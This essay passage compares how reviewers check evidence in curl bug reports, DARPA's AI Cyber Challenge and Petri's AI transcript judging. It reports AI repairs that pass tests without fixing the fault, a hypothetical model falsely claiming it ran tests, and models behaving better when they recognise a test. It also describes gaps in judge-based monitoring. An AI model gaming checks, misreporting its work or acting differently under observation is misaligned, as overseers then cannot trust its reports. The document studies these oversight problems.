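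In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October people should file reports of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Good evidence makes this practical, because a volunteer with a working reproducer doesn't need to trust the reporter. More serious reports remain private, so fewer people can check them.

### Scoring proof in a contest

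DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, made the same demand for proof in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for and repairing flaws in open-source software without human help. Under the AIxCC (2025) scoring guide, a system earned up to two points for an input that reproducibly crashed a program, nothing for an input that did not, and up to six points for a repair.

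Failed proofs and other inaccurate submissions also reduced the score for each challenge, through the multiplier

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was wrong half of the time lost only about 6% of its points, but one that was wrong three-quarters of the time lost about 32%. The formula therefore tolerated some mistakes while making it unprofitable to submit large numbers of guesses.

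One small part of the contest came close to comparing proof with free-form judgment. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings in the format that automatic code scanners use. Eight were valid and five were not, and the systems had to say which were which. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed how the teams had approached this:

| Team | Main basis for its verdicts | Warnings judged | Correct verdicts |
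|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | A matching crash | 1 | 1 |
| Fuzzing Brain | A matching crash, otherwise a model's judgment | 7 | 7 |
| Team Atlanta | A matching crash | 8 | 6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's judgment, or a matching crash if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
| Shellphish | A model's judgment | 13 | 9 |

The three teams that looked for a crash first were right in 14 of 16 verdicts, and the two that relied mainly on a model were right in 19 of 26. A crash can confirm a warning, but failing to produce one doesn't show that the warning is baseless, so the three crash-first teams never correctly rejected an invalid warning. Team Atlanta's two mistakes came from matching real crashes to invalid warnings, much as a reviewer might support an objection by quoting a real but irrelevant passage.

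These numbers are too small to show which approach is better, and the systems differed in many other ways. For instance, Trail of Bits' system stopped working partway through the contest.

Some real flaws were hard to demonstrate. One crashed a program only on the second run, so systems that tried their input once threw away a valid proof. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. An integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that stores it, showed up only with a particular error detector, and just one team handled it successfully. Triggering two flaws in curl required inputs that had been encrypted or similarly transformed, and no system constructed one.

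Programs that hang or run out of memory leave few clues about which flaw is responsible. In one document reader, an easily triggered hang also kept systems from reaching deeper flaws. Code without a harness, the small program that feeds it test inputs, could not affect the contest score. Outside the contest, a program that shows one person's files to another may never crash, so someone has to write a test for that harm.

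Three teams let their systems submit repairs for flaws the systems hadn't demonstrated. To reduce the penalties for mistakes, the teams limited the number of these repairs and delayed them, in one case until half the available time had passed. This resembles putting uncited objections in a second queue and setting stricter conditions for acting on them.

Tests were much less reliable as evidence that a repair was sound. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running an early 2025 model, a working proof for each of 63 planted flaws and asked it to repair them. For 53 flaws, it produced a repair that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found a correct repair for only 33. Some of the incorrect repairs stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting its cause. An overseer that approves work because the tests pass can miss such faults.

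### Quoting an AI system's transcript

Reviewers of AI conduct usually work from transcripts. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, both produces and judges them. An auditor model converses with the model under test, playing its users and simulating its tools. A judge model then reads the transcript and checks it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

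Petri's judge returns a score from 1 to 10 for each type of behaviour, a summary, a justification, and quotations from the transcript, according to documentation published by Safety Research. The technology site HackerNoon reports that the judge extracts the quotations first and then bases its analysis on them, so the evidence can influence the score. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helps people search large collections of agent transcripts and links its findings to the relevant passages.

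A linked quotation from a transcript is easy to look up but may prove less than the finding claims. Suppose a model being evaluated writes that it ran all the tests and they passed. To show that this is deception, a judge needs to quote the sentence and also cite evidence that the model never ran the tests. In Petri, the auditor simulates the tools, so the transcript should contain every tool call, and a search that finds no test run is strong evidence. The same search is weaker evidence for an agent in ordinary use, which may act through other programs that keep separate logs.

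Quotations also can't fully justify a score, because two people could read the same passage and disagree about whether it deserves a 4 or a 7.

Anthropic, which made Petri, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In a first demonstration, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and the judges picked out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. This saves a great deal of reading, but people who see only those transcripts can't discover what the judges overlooked in the others.

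There is little evidence that the judges agree with human reviewers. Anthropic's launch summary describes earlier auditing agents as able to flag misaligned behaviour reliably, but gives no rate of agreement between Petri's judge and human reviewers. In tests of Petri 2.0, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge every transcript independently. Comparing judges from three developers can expose a bias that only one of them has, such as leniency towards its own developer's models, but not a mistake that all three make. To find shared mistakes, people would have to read a random sample of transcripts, including low-scoring ones, before seeing the scores.

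A transcript of a test also doesn't show how the model would have behaved in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so an accurate quotation of its good behaviour could be misleading. Petri 2.0 uses more plausible scenarios and a classifier that checks for realism to reduce this problem.

### Choices that no source settles

Some reviews require a judgment that no quotation, calculation or test can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

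With only 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction. The 60% result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model systematically picks the wrong item in a pair. Still, three newer models did not improve on the earlier result, so better performance at finding bugs or proving theorems doesn't seem to have carried over to this task.

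A citation rule would not help much when an overseer compares research proposals. The overseer could quote both proposals accurately and still choose the worse one, because the choice depends on predicting which research will prove useful. Human experts disagree often enough that their verdicts are an unreliable standard for checking that choice. But evidence can support some objections, for example that someone has already published the planned experiment. An overseer could cite evidence for those and label the rest of its assessment as opinion.

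### Cost, auditability and what goes unseen

The three fields differ in which part of an objection is easy to check:

| Field | Quick to confirm | Slow to confirm | Likely to go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | A quotation or a calculation | Whether a cited paper supports a claim | Unpublished data and unreported experiments |
| Software | That an input makes a program fail | Whether the failure is dangerous, and whether a repair is right | Flaws that cause no crash or have no test harness |
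| AI transcripts | That the model wrote certain words | What the words show in context | Behaviour that no test scenario prompts |

Objections and repairs now take much less work to produce than to check. Zhang and colleagues spent about $340 on model use to have two agents repair the contest's planted flaws, but checking the results by hand took two person-weeks. A citation rule makes it easier to confirm the fact an objection cites. It helps less with deciding whether that fact matters, which now takes up much of the curl maintainers' time.

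Evidence for software objections is the easiest to check, because a stranger can rerun code that reproduces a bug. Transcripts are nearly as easy to consult, but people may interpret them differently. Scientific objections vary the most in how easy they are to check. Anyone can repeat a calculation, but checking a claim about another paper may require access to that paper and knowledge of the field.

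Reviewing real work does not directly measure what the review missed. The maintainers of curl, for example, can count the false reports they receive but not the flaws that nobody reports. The audit of peer reviewers and DARPA's contest could measure misses because they used planted faults. A developer could do something similar for transcripts by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the judge reports it. But this method measures misses only among the faults that someone thought to plant. The systems in DARPA's contest also found 25 previously unknown flaws in the real software around the planted ones.
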